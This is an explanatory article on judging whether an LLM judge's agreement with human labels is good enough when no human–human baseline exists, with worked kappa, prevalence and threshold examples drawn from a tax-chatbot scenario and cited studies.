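# How good must an LLM judge be? Setting acceptance thresholds without a human agreement baseline

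## LLM judges, agreement scores and the missing human baseline

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text, and an LLM judge is one used to grade the output of other systems. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, while a model can grade thousands of summaries, translations or chatbot replies with little human effort. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the process as a function in which the model receives the item and a context, usually a prompt containing the grading criteria, and returns an evaluation. The evaluation may be a score from 1 to 10, a yes or no, a preference between two candidate answers, or a choice from a longer list.

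For example, a company whose chatbot answers questions about tax returns might write a prompt that gives the judge a customer's question, the chatbot's answer and a rule for what counts as acceptable. The judge returns "pass" or "fail".

These verdicts can be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, reports that judges may prefer whichever answer comes first in a pair, favour long answers, or overrate fluent but weak reasoning. So developers usually validate a judge before they rely on it. A person labels a sample of the same items, and the developers calculate how closely the judge's labels match the person's. Any number that expresses this match is an agreement score.

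Developers commonly judge whether the score is high enough by comparing it with a human baseline called inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely human annotators match one another when they label the same items. If two accountants agree on 88% of the chatbot's answers, it would be odd to demand 99% from the judge. Often, though, nobody has measured how well the accountants agree, so the company has to set a threshold without a human baseline.

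### Measuring agreement

Suppose one accountant labels 100 of the chatbot's answers and the judge grades the same 100.

| | Accountant: pass | Accountant: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge: fail | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match, here 70 + 15 = 85 out of 100. It is easy to understand, but a useless judge can score well on it. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would reach 75%, because the accountant passed 75 of the 100 answers.

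Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The judge passes 80% of answers and the accountant 75%, so by chance both would pass an answer 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time. That makes Pe 0.65, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains the fraction, the numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance and the denominator is the agreement beyond chance that perfectly matched raters would achieve. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that passes everything gets exactly 0.

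Kappa is sensitive to prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to a category. If both raters had passed half the answers and still agreed on 85, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.70. Li and colleagues cite a real validation in which one rating dominated, and the judge had raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.59. A much-cited scale labels ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" and "substantial", but it doesn't adjust for prevalence.

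Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and works with any number of raters, with ordered or numerical scales, and with missing ratings. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

All these measures combine both kinds of mistake into one number. If the company mainly wants to catch bad answers, it should also look at sensitivity, the share of bad answers that the judge rejects, and specificity, the share of good answers that it passes. With the accountant's labels as the reference, the judge has 85% agreement but passes ten of the 25 bad answers, so its sensitivity is 15/25, or 60%. Its specificity is 70/75, or 93%.

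Judges that give scores instead of verdicts need a different measure. A common one is Kendall's tau, which compares the order of two lists. It is the number of answer pairs that the judge and the expert put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Variants of the formula handle ties. If an expert ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the judge swaps B and C, five of the six pairs match and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Tau doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so a judge that gives every answer two points too many can still reach 1. Li and colleagues therefore advise reading correlation and agreement separately.

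### Quality, score and cut-off

The 85% in the table is the share of answers that the judge and the accountant label the same way. Judge accuracy, the share of items on which the judge gives the true label, can be higher or lower. Suppose the accountant was wrong on six of the 15 answers where the two differ and right everywhere else. The judge's accuracy is then 91%. If the accountant was right on all 15, but both were wrong on five of the answers where they agree, the judge's accuracy is 80%. The table is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we would need to know something about expert accuracy, the share of items that the accountant labels correctly, which is usually unknown as well.

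A judge's agreement score can depend heavily on who supplies the human labels. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had an open model with 32 billion parameters rate 1,600 news summaries that two groups of people had already rated. The model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of three experts and at 0.04, almost no relation, with the average of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were not guessing. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, whereas the experts' ratings did distinguish between systems.

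Expertise may not fully explain the result, because the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once. The result also comes from a single dataset and would be hard to repeat, because only this one, of the 13 resources for validating judges that Narayanan audited, allowed the comparison item by item. Even so, the same judge would look respectable or worthless depending on which group a developer hired. In the healthcare review, Li and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%.

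The cut-off, or threshold, is the score that a judge must reach before the company will use it, and somebody has to choose that score. On the same evidence, the company accepts the tax judge with a cut-off of 0.5 on kappa and rejects it with a cut-off of 0.6.

### Who labelled what

The evidence a developer can use to justify a cut-off depends on how the human labels were collected. It is most informative to have several annotators label the same items, because judge–human agreement can then be compared with human–human agreement on one scale. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which uses a judge to detect rubric violations in model responses, had six annotators work in pairs, with each pair labelling 30 of 90 responses. The judge agreed with the annotators on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another on 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

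A second person need not label the whole sample. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second expert independently labelled 100 of those. On one of the labels, the judge's kappa against the first expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between the two experts. The low agreement probably comes from the coding scheme, which draws distinctions that people also find hard to apply.

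When a single expert labels everything, the developer can rank candidate judges by how closely each agrees with that expert, but cannot tell how closely another competent person would have agreed. In *LaajMeter*, Amram, Farchi and colleagues (2025) single out this kind of benchmark as one where it remains unclear how much agreement to expect from a good judge. For *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), one author sorted 50 model errors into three types and agreed with the judge on 39 of them, a kappa of 0.633. On the two types that mattered most for the paper's argument, they agreed on 37 of 40. Both figures may well be good, but one person's labels cannot show whether a second person would have agreed with the author more or less often than the judge did.

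Several experts may also divide the items among themselves. The developer can then score the judge against the pooled labels, or against each expert's portion, but cannot calculate human–human agreement, since no item has two human labels. Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing ratings, but it cannot be calculated here either, because it excludes items with only one rating. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025), seven experts rated explanations of COBOL code with no overlap between their items.

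When annotators label separate portions of the data, differences between a judge's agreement scores with each annotator are also hard to interpret. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three judges to decide whether claims in AI-generated search answers had support, and two annotators checked them on separate samples of about 100 claims each. The judges matched one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and the other on 90% to 95%. The first annotator may have been more lenient, which is roughly how the paper explains part of the gap, or that sample may have held harder claims, and separate samples alone cannot show which. However, the two annotators had tested the coding scheme on 49 shared claims beforehand and agreed on 87.8%, which provides a partial human baseline.

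Without any human labels, a developer can still run the judge twice and compare the results, compare several judges, or check whether the judge gives higher scores to outputs already known to be better. Consistency alone is little evidence that a judge is accurate, because a judge that passes every tax answer, right or wrong, is perfectly consistent.

### Why the second label is so often missing

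The most obvious reason for the missing human baseline is money. A budget for 200 labels buys either 200 answers labelled once or 100 answers labelled by two accountants. The larger sample gives a steadier agreement score, but a developer who chooses it gives up the human baseline. A second label is even harder to justify when experts are expensive and slow, and *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, describes clinicians, financial analysts and legal practitioners this way. It also warns that inconsistent expert labels undermine the validation of even a well-designed judge. The fields where developers are most tempted to skip the second expert may therefore be the ones where they most need to know how much two experts differ. For legacy programming languages, Fandina and colleagues report that experts are also becoming scarce.

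Evidence on LLM judges is also limited by language. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, as of November 2025. They found 650 papers matching their keywords for LLM judges, but only 49 of these also mentioned multilingual work or low-resource languages, meaning languages with little labelled data. After reading the 49, they kept 33 in which a model actually served as an evaluator.

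Of the 33 papers, 23 compare the judge with human labels or an existing answer key in at least one language. Eight report no such check, and two test only whether the judge is consistent with itself. In one of those two, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank the same responses five times in shuffled order, and only 8.4% of the top-ranked responses kept their rank in all five rankings.

The count of 23 probably makes the field look better than it is. A paper needs only one annotator's labels to be counted, so the count doesn't show how many of these papers have a human baseline. A check in one language also doesn't cover the others. Doğruöz and colleagues describe a dialogue judge built for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese whose developers compared it with human ratings only in English.

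Low-resource languages appear in 19 of the 33 papers, and three of the eight papers without any human check use LLM judges on these languages. One uses GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justifies this by citing the model's general multilingual ability. Yet Doğruöz and colleagues also point to direct tests in which agreement between people and the judge fell for Bengali and Odia. Models are weakest in the languages with the least human reference data, so developers have the least to check a judge against when it is most likely to be wrong.

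Amram and colleagues reduce the problem for a developer in this position to two questions: whether the chosen metric is suitable for evaluating judges, and what value of it is acceptable. The tax example shows why suitability needs checking. The working judge has 85% agreement and the judge that passes everything has 75%, but their kappas are 0.57 and 0. The acceptable value is harder to find. A kappa of 0.57 would look excellent if two accountants reached 0.60 with each other and poor if they reached 0.90, but the company has only one accountant and so can't measure that agreement.

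## Conventional cut-offs and why they do not transfer

A company with one accountant and a kappa of 0.57 will probably look for a published cut-off to compare that kappa with. There are several, most of which come from medical statistics and content analysis (the systematic coding of texts) and predate LLM judges by decades.

### Where the numbers come from

The best-known scale for kappa uses labels such as "moderate" and "substantial". Landis and Koch (1977) introduced it in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* while reanalysing a study in which two neurologists sorted patient records from Winnipeg and New Orleans into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. Landis and Koch wanted consistent names for different levels of kappa, so they divided the scale at steps of 0.2. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks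 for discussing that one example. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg records and 48% of the New Orleans records, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair". Landis and Koch did not argue that a "substantial" kappa was high enough for any particular purpose.

Two rival scales followed. The statistician Douglas Altman (1991) kept the divisions and changed some labels, while Joseph Fleiss (1981) drew only two lines, at 0.40 and 0.75. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, set the three side by side:

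| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good | Intermediate to good, then excellent from 0.75 |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, prefers the wording of Altman's version, partly because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. Bland says that how large kappa should be depends on what the assessment is for. Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, states that the guidelines of Landis and Koch and of Fleiss lack theoretical support, and that Bakeman and colleagues had already concluded in 1997 that no single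 kappa is universally acceptable.

Klaus Krippendorff's limits for content analysis have more of an argument behind them. Researchers who follow them rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. The higher figure goes back to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when the coding is less reliable than that. This matters to researchers looking for correlations, but the tax company wants to keep wrong answers away from customers, which gives it no particular reason to choose 0.80. Krippendorff's later work also leaves the choice open. According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a help page for text-coding software, the 2019 edition lists the sample sizes needed for minimum alphas of 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900.

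The habit of accepting a judge at 80% raw agreement is harder to defend. Bland constructs two observers who each agree with a third observer on 80 of 100 items. One has a kappa of 0.37, and the other, who always answers "no", has a kappa of 0, which means its agreement is no better than chance.

The same judge can pass under one of these conventions and fail under another. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person relabelled 521 fields from bibliography entries and agreed with the LLM judge on 80.4% of them, a kappa of 0.67. The paper describes this as below the commonly used 0.70 benchmark for "substantial" agreement, although Landis and Koch start that band at 0.61. *LAMUS* (2026), which presents a collection of labelled legal arguments, cites 0.67 as an accepted minimum in language technology and 0.70 in legal annotation. The bibliography judge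 passes by raw agreement, counts as "substantial" or "good" on two of the scales, and fails at 0.70 and 0.80. The published counts give a kappa of 0.671, which is 0.004 above Krippendorff's lower limit.

### One judge, many kappas

Suppose a judge rejects 90% of bad answers and passes 90% of good ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The company scores it against the true labels, first on 1,000 answers, half of them bad, and then on 1,000 answers, 5% of them bad.

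| | 50% bad | 5% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers rejected | 450 | 45 |
| Bad answers passed | 50 | 5 |
| Good answers passed | 450 | 855 |
| Good answers rejected | 50 | 95 |
| Observed agreement (Po) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share the judge rejects | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.824 |
| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 | (0.90 − 0.824) / 0.176 = 0.43 |

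The judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both columns. Kappa falls because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. With 5% bad answers, agreement beyond chance can be at most 0.176, and the judge's 10% error rate removes more than half of that. With 10% bad answers its kappa would be 0.59, and with 1% it would be 0.14. To reach 0.80 with 5% bad answers, a judge would have to label about 97.7% of the good answers and 97.7% of the bad answers correctly, which is less than a quarter as many mistakes.

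The fall in kappa reflects a real change, but how much it matters depends on how a company uses the judge, which a cut-off on kappa ignores. With 5% bad answers, 95 of the judge's 140 rejections are wrong, so a company that has an accountant recheck every rejection would waste two thirds of that work. The judge is still adequate for a company that withholds rejected answers and can tolerate losing some good ones, because it catches nine in ten bad answers as before.

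The composition of the validation sample matters for the same reason. A developer who expects 5% bad answers has good reason to add more of them to the sample, since 100 random answers would contain only about five. But, as Bland points out, a sample with extra items from a rare category gives a higher kappa than the population it came from. This judge could have a kappa of 0.80 in validation and 0.43 on the answers customers receive.

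Both figures also assume perfect reference labels. Bland gives a formula for the kappa between two raters who are each right with the same probability and make their errors independently. If the judge and the accountant are each right 90% of the time, their kappa is 0.64 at 50% prevalence and 0.25 at 5%.

### Adjusting for prevalence

Some researchers switch to a coefficient that prevalence affects less. PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 0.5 for two categories, so it equals 2Po − 1. AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, sets it at 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of items given one of the labels, averaged over the two raters. The judge in the table has a PABAK of 0.80 in both columns, and its AC1 is 0.80 in the first and 0.88 in the second.

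Silveira and Siqueira compared ten coefficients on more than a million two-by-two tables and recommended AC1 and Holley and Guilford's G, which is the same as PABAK for such tables. Some research on LLM judges uses both coefficients in place of kappa, including *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), which reports them as a check on its human labels. On one set of 200 answer pairs, two annotators agreed 92% of the time, with a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.92.

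The adjustment brings back a problem that kappa solves, which is that a judge can score well by passing everything. If 5% of answers are bad, such a judge is right 95% of the time and has a kappa of 0, but its PABAK is 0.90 and its AC1 is 0.95. On both of these adjusted measures, it scores higher than the judge that catches nine in ten bad answers.

PABAK and AC1 also don't establish what value is enough, so in practice people use the old bands. The R Documentation page for *landis.koch*, part of a statistics package, presents the Landis and Koch scale as suitable for AC1 as well as kappa. On that scale, the judge in the second column is "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

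### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Real judges also change bands from one dataset to another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three public benchmarks in which a judge compares two answers. MT-Bench supplies expert preferences between chatbot answers and allows ties, JudgeBench marks which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

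| Kappa | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Range across all 21 judges | 0.376–0.511 | 0.271–0.875 | 0.616–0.898 |
| Judges at 0.61 or above | 0 | 8 | 21 |

If a developer required "substantial" agreement, every judge would fail on MT-Bench and pass on RewardBench. The ranking of judges also changes between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

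Prevalence can explain only part of this, because the tasks differ. Preferences between two chatbot answers are partly a matter of taste, while JudgeBench requires the judge to work out which answer is right, and weaker models often can't. Harder items can have the same effect within a single task. In the healthcare review, Li and colleagues cite a judge whose kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on concepts that researchers had deliberately altered. The judge was in fact worse on the altered concepts, and nobody could have predicted this from its score on the ordinary ones.

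Norman and colleagues also compared kappa with exact match, a form of percent agreement. On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. A judge with 85% exact match on MT-Bench had a kappa of about 0.48.

They attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that explains only part of it, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. The rest probably arises because exact match excludes the items that humans called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Subtracting 40 points from any published agreement figure is therefore not a sound way to estimate its kappa. The differences in kappa between benchmarks do not depend on this comparison.

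From these results Norman and colleagues derive a minimum protocol for validating a judge before deployment:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside exact match, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, and measure how far the first position's share of wins departs from one half.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, without reusing stored responses.
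4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If agreement between repeated runs exceeds 0.95, confirm that the position bias from step 2 is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The last step guards against judges that are consistently biased. Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeat agreement in the study (0.992) and the largest position bias (0.192).

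The protocol sets a limit for position bias but no minimum kappa, so a developer who completes all five steps still has to decide whether the judge's kappa is high enough.

### One annotator and fifty items

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* uses a conventional band in place of the missing human baseline. The researchers disabled selected components of a language model, and an LLM judge sorted the resulting errors into incoherent output, failure to retrieve information, and other. One author checked 50 errors blind and agreed with the judge on 78% of them, for a kappa of 0.633, which the paper places in the "substantial" band.

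Fifty items are too few to support that label. The author used the three categories 23, 21 and 6 times and the judge used them 20, 24 and 6 times, so chance agreement is (23 × 20 + 21 × 24 + 6 × 6) / 50² = 0.40. Bland gives an approximate standard error for kappa:

SE = √[Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²)] = √[0.78 × 0.22 / (50 × 0.60²)] = 0.098

The 95% interval is 0.633 ± 1.96 × 0.098, or about 0.44 to 0.82. It runs from the "moderate" band through all of "substantial" and into "almost perfect". It also contains 0.667, 0.70 and 0.80, so we can't tell from these labels whether the judge meets any of those cut-offs.

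The sample was also more evenly balanced than the data. The judge had put 48% of the sampled errors under failure to retrieve, compared with 92% in one of the full sets of results, for Chinese questions from the MMLU-ProX benchmark. If the author had agreed with the judge at the same rate within each category in that set, raw agreement would be about 79%, almost unchanged, but kappa would be about 0.34. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 labels, but it is two bands lower. The choice of categories can also raise kappa. When the researchers left out every item that either rater had labelled "other", it rose to 0.851, which is "almost perfect".

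The paper's main results are drops in benchmark accuracy, which do not depend on the judge, so a small check may have been reasonable. But the word "substantial" makes the check sound more conclusive than it was.

*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports similar kappas for its judge, 0.69 with one human reviewer and 0.64 with another. The two reviewers also graded the same answers and reached a kappa of 0.82 with each other. Comparing these figures shows that the judge falls somewhat short of a second human, and the label "substantial" adds no information to that comparison.

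### The case for a fixed number

Fixed cut-offs have advantages, including comparability. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, objected that dialogue researchers defended their labels with several different statistics, none easy to interpret or compare, and urged the field to adopt kappa as content analysts had done. According to He, Baker and colleagues, in *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen’s Kappa*, kappa remains in use partly because it has a standard interpretation and reviewers expect it. An AgreeStat handbook adds that researchers with long experience of kappa have found the Landis and Koch scale useful.

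A fixed cut-off that somebody else chose decades ago also makes it harder for developers to pick a threshold that suits their results. Without one, a developer who has spent weeks on a judge and then sees a kappa of 0.57 can easily think of reasons why 0.55 is enough.

Agreement scores are less comparable across studies than they look, since the same judge can score 0.80 on one sample and 0.43 on another. Readers could compare studies more reliably if researchers published the full table of counts, from which anyone can calculate kappa, sensitivity and specificity.

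Conventional cut-offs also impose weaker discipline, because a researcher can still choose among 0.61, 0.667, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 after seeing the score. He et al. discuss two papers by one research group that used 0.65 and 0.70. A researcher can also change what goes into the score. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, leaving out one type of field raises kappa from 0.67 to 0.77, and leaving out a second raises it to 0.84. The paper explains the exclusions and reports all three figures, but a cut-off of 0.70 would not stop a less careful researcher from reporting only the highest.

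Writing a threshold down before seeing the score keeps a developer from moving it, and a threshold made for one task can be written down as early as a conventional one. The tax company could record in advance that the judge must reject at least 90% of bad answers and pass at least 80% of good ones, and could fix the size and composition of the sample at the same time. Norman and colleagues similarly recorded seven hypotheses before testing the newest models. They later reported that one had failed badly, because they had expected kappas of at most 0.05 on RewardBench and the judges reached 0.62 to 0.90. They kept the record internally, so outsiders cannot verify its date. A company could avoid this problem by using a public registry.

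A developer who wants the judge to pass can still commit to a low threshold in advance, and an outside convention offers some protection against this. The company would need to explain why it chose 90% rather than 70%, for instance by citing what a wrong tax answer costs a customer or how many bad answers a second accountant would catch.

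## What a human baseline supplies, and what is lost without one

A human baseline gives the tax company a reason for its threshold, which a convention can't do. If two competent accountants label the same answers, they will disagree on some, because some answers are borderline and both accountants make mistakes. A judge that matched the first accountant on every answer would also copy that accountant's mistakes. So it makes little sense to require the judge to agree with one accountant more closely than a second accountant does. A judge that agrees about as closely as the second accountant is plausibly as good as another accountant.

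### One equation with two unknowns

A simple case shows how agreement depends on accuracy. Suppose half the answers are good and half are bad. The judge labels an answer correctly with probability a and the expert does so with probability e, whether the answer is good or bad. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the judge is no more likely to be wrong on an answer that the expert gets wrong.

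With two labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Po = ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)

Each of them uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (Po − 0.5) / 0.5, or 2Po − 1. Substituting Po gives

κ = 4ae − 2a − 2e + 1 = (2a − 1)(2e − 1)

Each factor is 0 for a rater who flips a coin and 1 for a rater who is always right. Two experts of equal accuracy e have a kappa of (2e − 1)² with each other. If two accountants reach 0.64, then 2e − 1 is 0.80 and each is right 90% of the time. If the judge's kappa with each accountant is 0.60, then 2a − 1 is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, and the judge is right 87.5% of the time.

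A company with one accountant has only the judge's kappa, which is one equation with two unknowns. A kappa of 0.60 fits every row of this table:

| Expert accuracy | Judge accuracy | Kappa two such experts would reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.64 |
| 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The judge gets one answer in five wrong in the top row and none wrong in the bottom row, where every disagreement is the expert's mistake. The judge is worse than the expert in the first three rows and better in the last two.

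Even with only the single kappa, we know that the judge's factor is at least 0.60 and its accuracy at least 0.80, because the expert's factor cannot exceed 1. Kappa also ranks candidate judges correctly, because the same expert's errors shrink all their kappas by the same proportion. Both conclusions hold only if the judge and the expert make mistakes independently. A judge that shares the expert's misconceptions gets a higher kappa than its accuracy warrants.

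The formula also shows that a judge can exceed the human baseline. If experts are right 90% of the time, a perfect judge has a kappa of 0.80 with each of them, while the experts reach only 0.64 with one another. The highest kappa a judge can reach with an expert is the square root of the human–human kappa. Narayanan uses the corresponding rule for correlations, in which the highest achievable correlation is the square root of the reliability of the annotators' average.

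The factors also multiply when there are more than two labels, or when some labels are rare, provided each rater gives the true label except on some share of items, where they draw a label at random according to how common each label is. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulate annotators of this kind. If the share is η for both annotators, the kappa between them is (1 − η)². That gives 0.81 for η = 0.1 and 0.25 for η = 0.5, close to the simulated values of about 0.8 and 0.2. If raters instead make mistakes equally often on common and rare labels, kappa also depends on prevalence, as it did for the judge with 5% bad answers.

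### Similar kappas, different verdicts

*Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tests whether language models abandon a position when a user attacks it with philosophical arguments. GPT-4o judges whether each response holds the position or gives way. Its kappa with human labels on 152 responses was 0.514, which would fail most conventional cut-offs. But two people labelled 30 of the same responses, and their kappa with each other was only 0.395. On those 30, the judge's kappa with the humans was 0.405 to 0.469, so it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. Most of the disagreements were about responses that gave way only partly.

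These figures allow a rough estimate of accuracy. The two people agreed on 70% of responses. Together with their kappa, this implies chance agreement of about 0.50, so the formula for equally common labels is a fair approximation. If 0.405 and 0.469 are the judge's kappas with the two annotators, the three pairs of raters give three equations for three unknown accuracies, and the judge's factor is √(0.405 × 0.469 / 0.395) = 0.69. The judge would then be right about 85% of the time, and the annotators about 79% and 84%.

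With only 30 responses, however, the human–human kappa is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.73 by Bland's approximate formula. The judge also has to be compared with the humans on those same 30 responses. Comparing its 0.514 on all 152 with the humans' 0.395 would overstate its advantage if the other 122 were easier.

A judge with nearly the same kappa looks much worse in Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*. Their system simulates visitors to a website and recommends improvements, and GPT-5.4 judges whether each recommendation is useful. On 43 recommendations, the judge's kappa with the majority vote of three experts was 0.48, while the experts' average kappa with one another was 0.724. The paper treats 0.724 as the ceiling and concludes that the judge reaches 67% of human agreement. A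 newer model, GPT-5.5, reached a kappa of 0.591, or 82% of the ceiling.

The verdict depends on which human figure is the baseline. The experts first labelled the recommendations independently and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38 (Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters). They then discussed their disagreements, changed nine labels and reached 0.72, which is evidently where the 0.724 comes from. The judge's 0.48, which involved no such discussion, is higher than the experts' independent 0.38.

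That comparison in turn makes the judge look better than it is, because a majority vote is easier to agree with than a single expert. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time would have a kappa of 0.64 with one expert but 0.76 with the majority. Chowdhury and colleagues would need the judge's kappa with each expert's first-round labels to find out whether it is as good as an expert.

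### Testing a judge against a group of annotators

With three or more annotators, a developer can replace "about as closely" with an explicit test. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, collected 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets. Three experts compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, and 54 models did the same task as judges. The test has four steps:

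1. Correlate the judge's scores with the average of the three experts' scores, and reject the judge if the correlation is below 0.80.
2. Calculate the judge's kappa with each expert and average the three values.
3. Calculate the kappa for each pair of experts, and take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those values.
4. Calculate z = (judge's average kappa − μ) / σ. A judge with z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent".

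Thirty-six models passed the correlation step and 27 passed the whole test, 23 as human-like and four as super-consistent. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.728 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but the model failed because the experts' mean kappa was 0.801.

The published z-scores are not quite consistent with that mean. GPT-4.1 has a z-score of +0.41 even though its kappa of 0.792 is below the mean of 0.801, and the z-scores cross zero at a kappa of about 0.78. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B have almost identical kappas (0.728 and 0.730) but z-scores of −1.55 and −2.73. The paper explains that the human figures change with the judge under test, but its formula uses only pairs of humans, which should give the same μ and σ every time. A developer who reuses the 0.801 mean would therefore classify some judges differently from the paper.

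The width of the accepted range is also fragile, since σ comes from only three pairs of experts. If agreement happens to vary widely across those pairs, σ is large and weaker judges pass. The z-score formula doesn't include the number of items, so a judge tested on 30 answers faces the same range as one tested on 1,994.

The super-consistent judges agree with the experts more closely than the experts agree with one another. If mistakes are independent, such a judge is more accurate than a typical expert. But a judge can get the same result by following the most common human reading and ignoring subtleties on which experts have good reason to differ. Han and colleagues offer both explanations and say their benchmark cannot distinguish between them.

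The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues does take the number of items into account. It needs at least three annotators and at least 30 shared items, and 50 to 100 are usually enough. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who chose the judge's label, and the share who chose the excluded annotator's label.
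2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the excluded annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's proportion is significantly greater than the annotator's proportion minus an allowance called epsilon. If it is, the judge "wins" against that annotator.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests.
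5. Accept the judge if its winning rate, the share of annotators it wins against, is at least 0.5.

Suppose three accountants label 100 tax answers, and the judge gives the same label as the first accountant on 80. On the other 20, the remaining two accountants both agree with the judge on seven, both agree with the first accountant on nine, and split on four. The judge therefore matches the other two at least as well as the first accountant does on 80 + 4 + 7 = 91 answers, and the first accountant matches them at least as well as the judge does on 80 + 4 + 9 = 93. With epsilon at 0.2, the judge wins if its 0.91 is significantly greater than 0.93 − 0.2 = 0.73, which it is (t = −4.5). With epsilon at 0, the judge would have to score significantly higher than the accountant, which it does not.

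Epsilon is how much worse than a person the judge may be in return for cheaper and faster labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, so a developer who sets epsilon also decides how strict to be.

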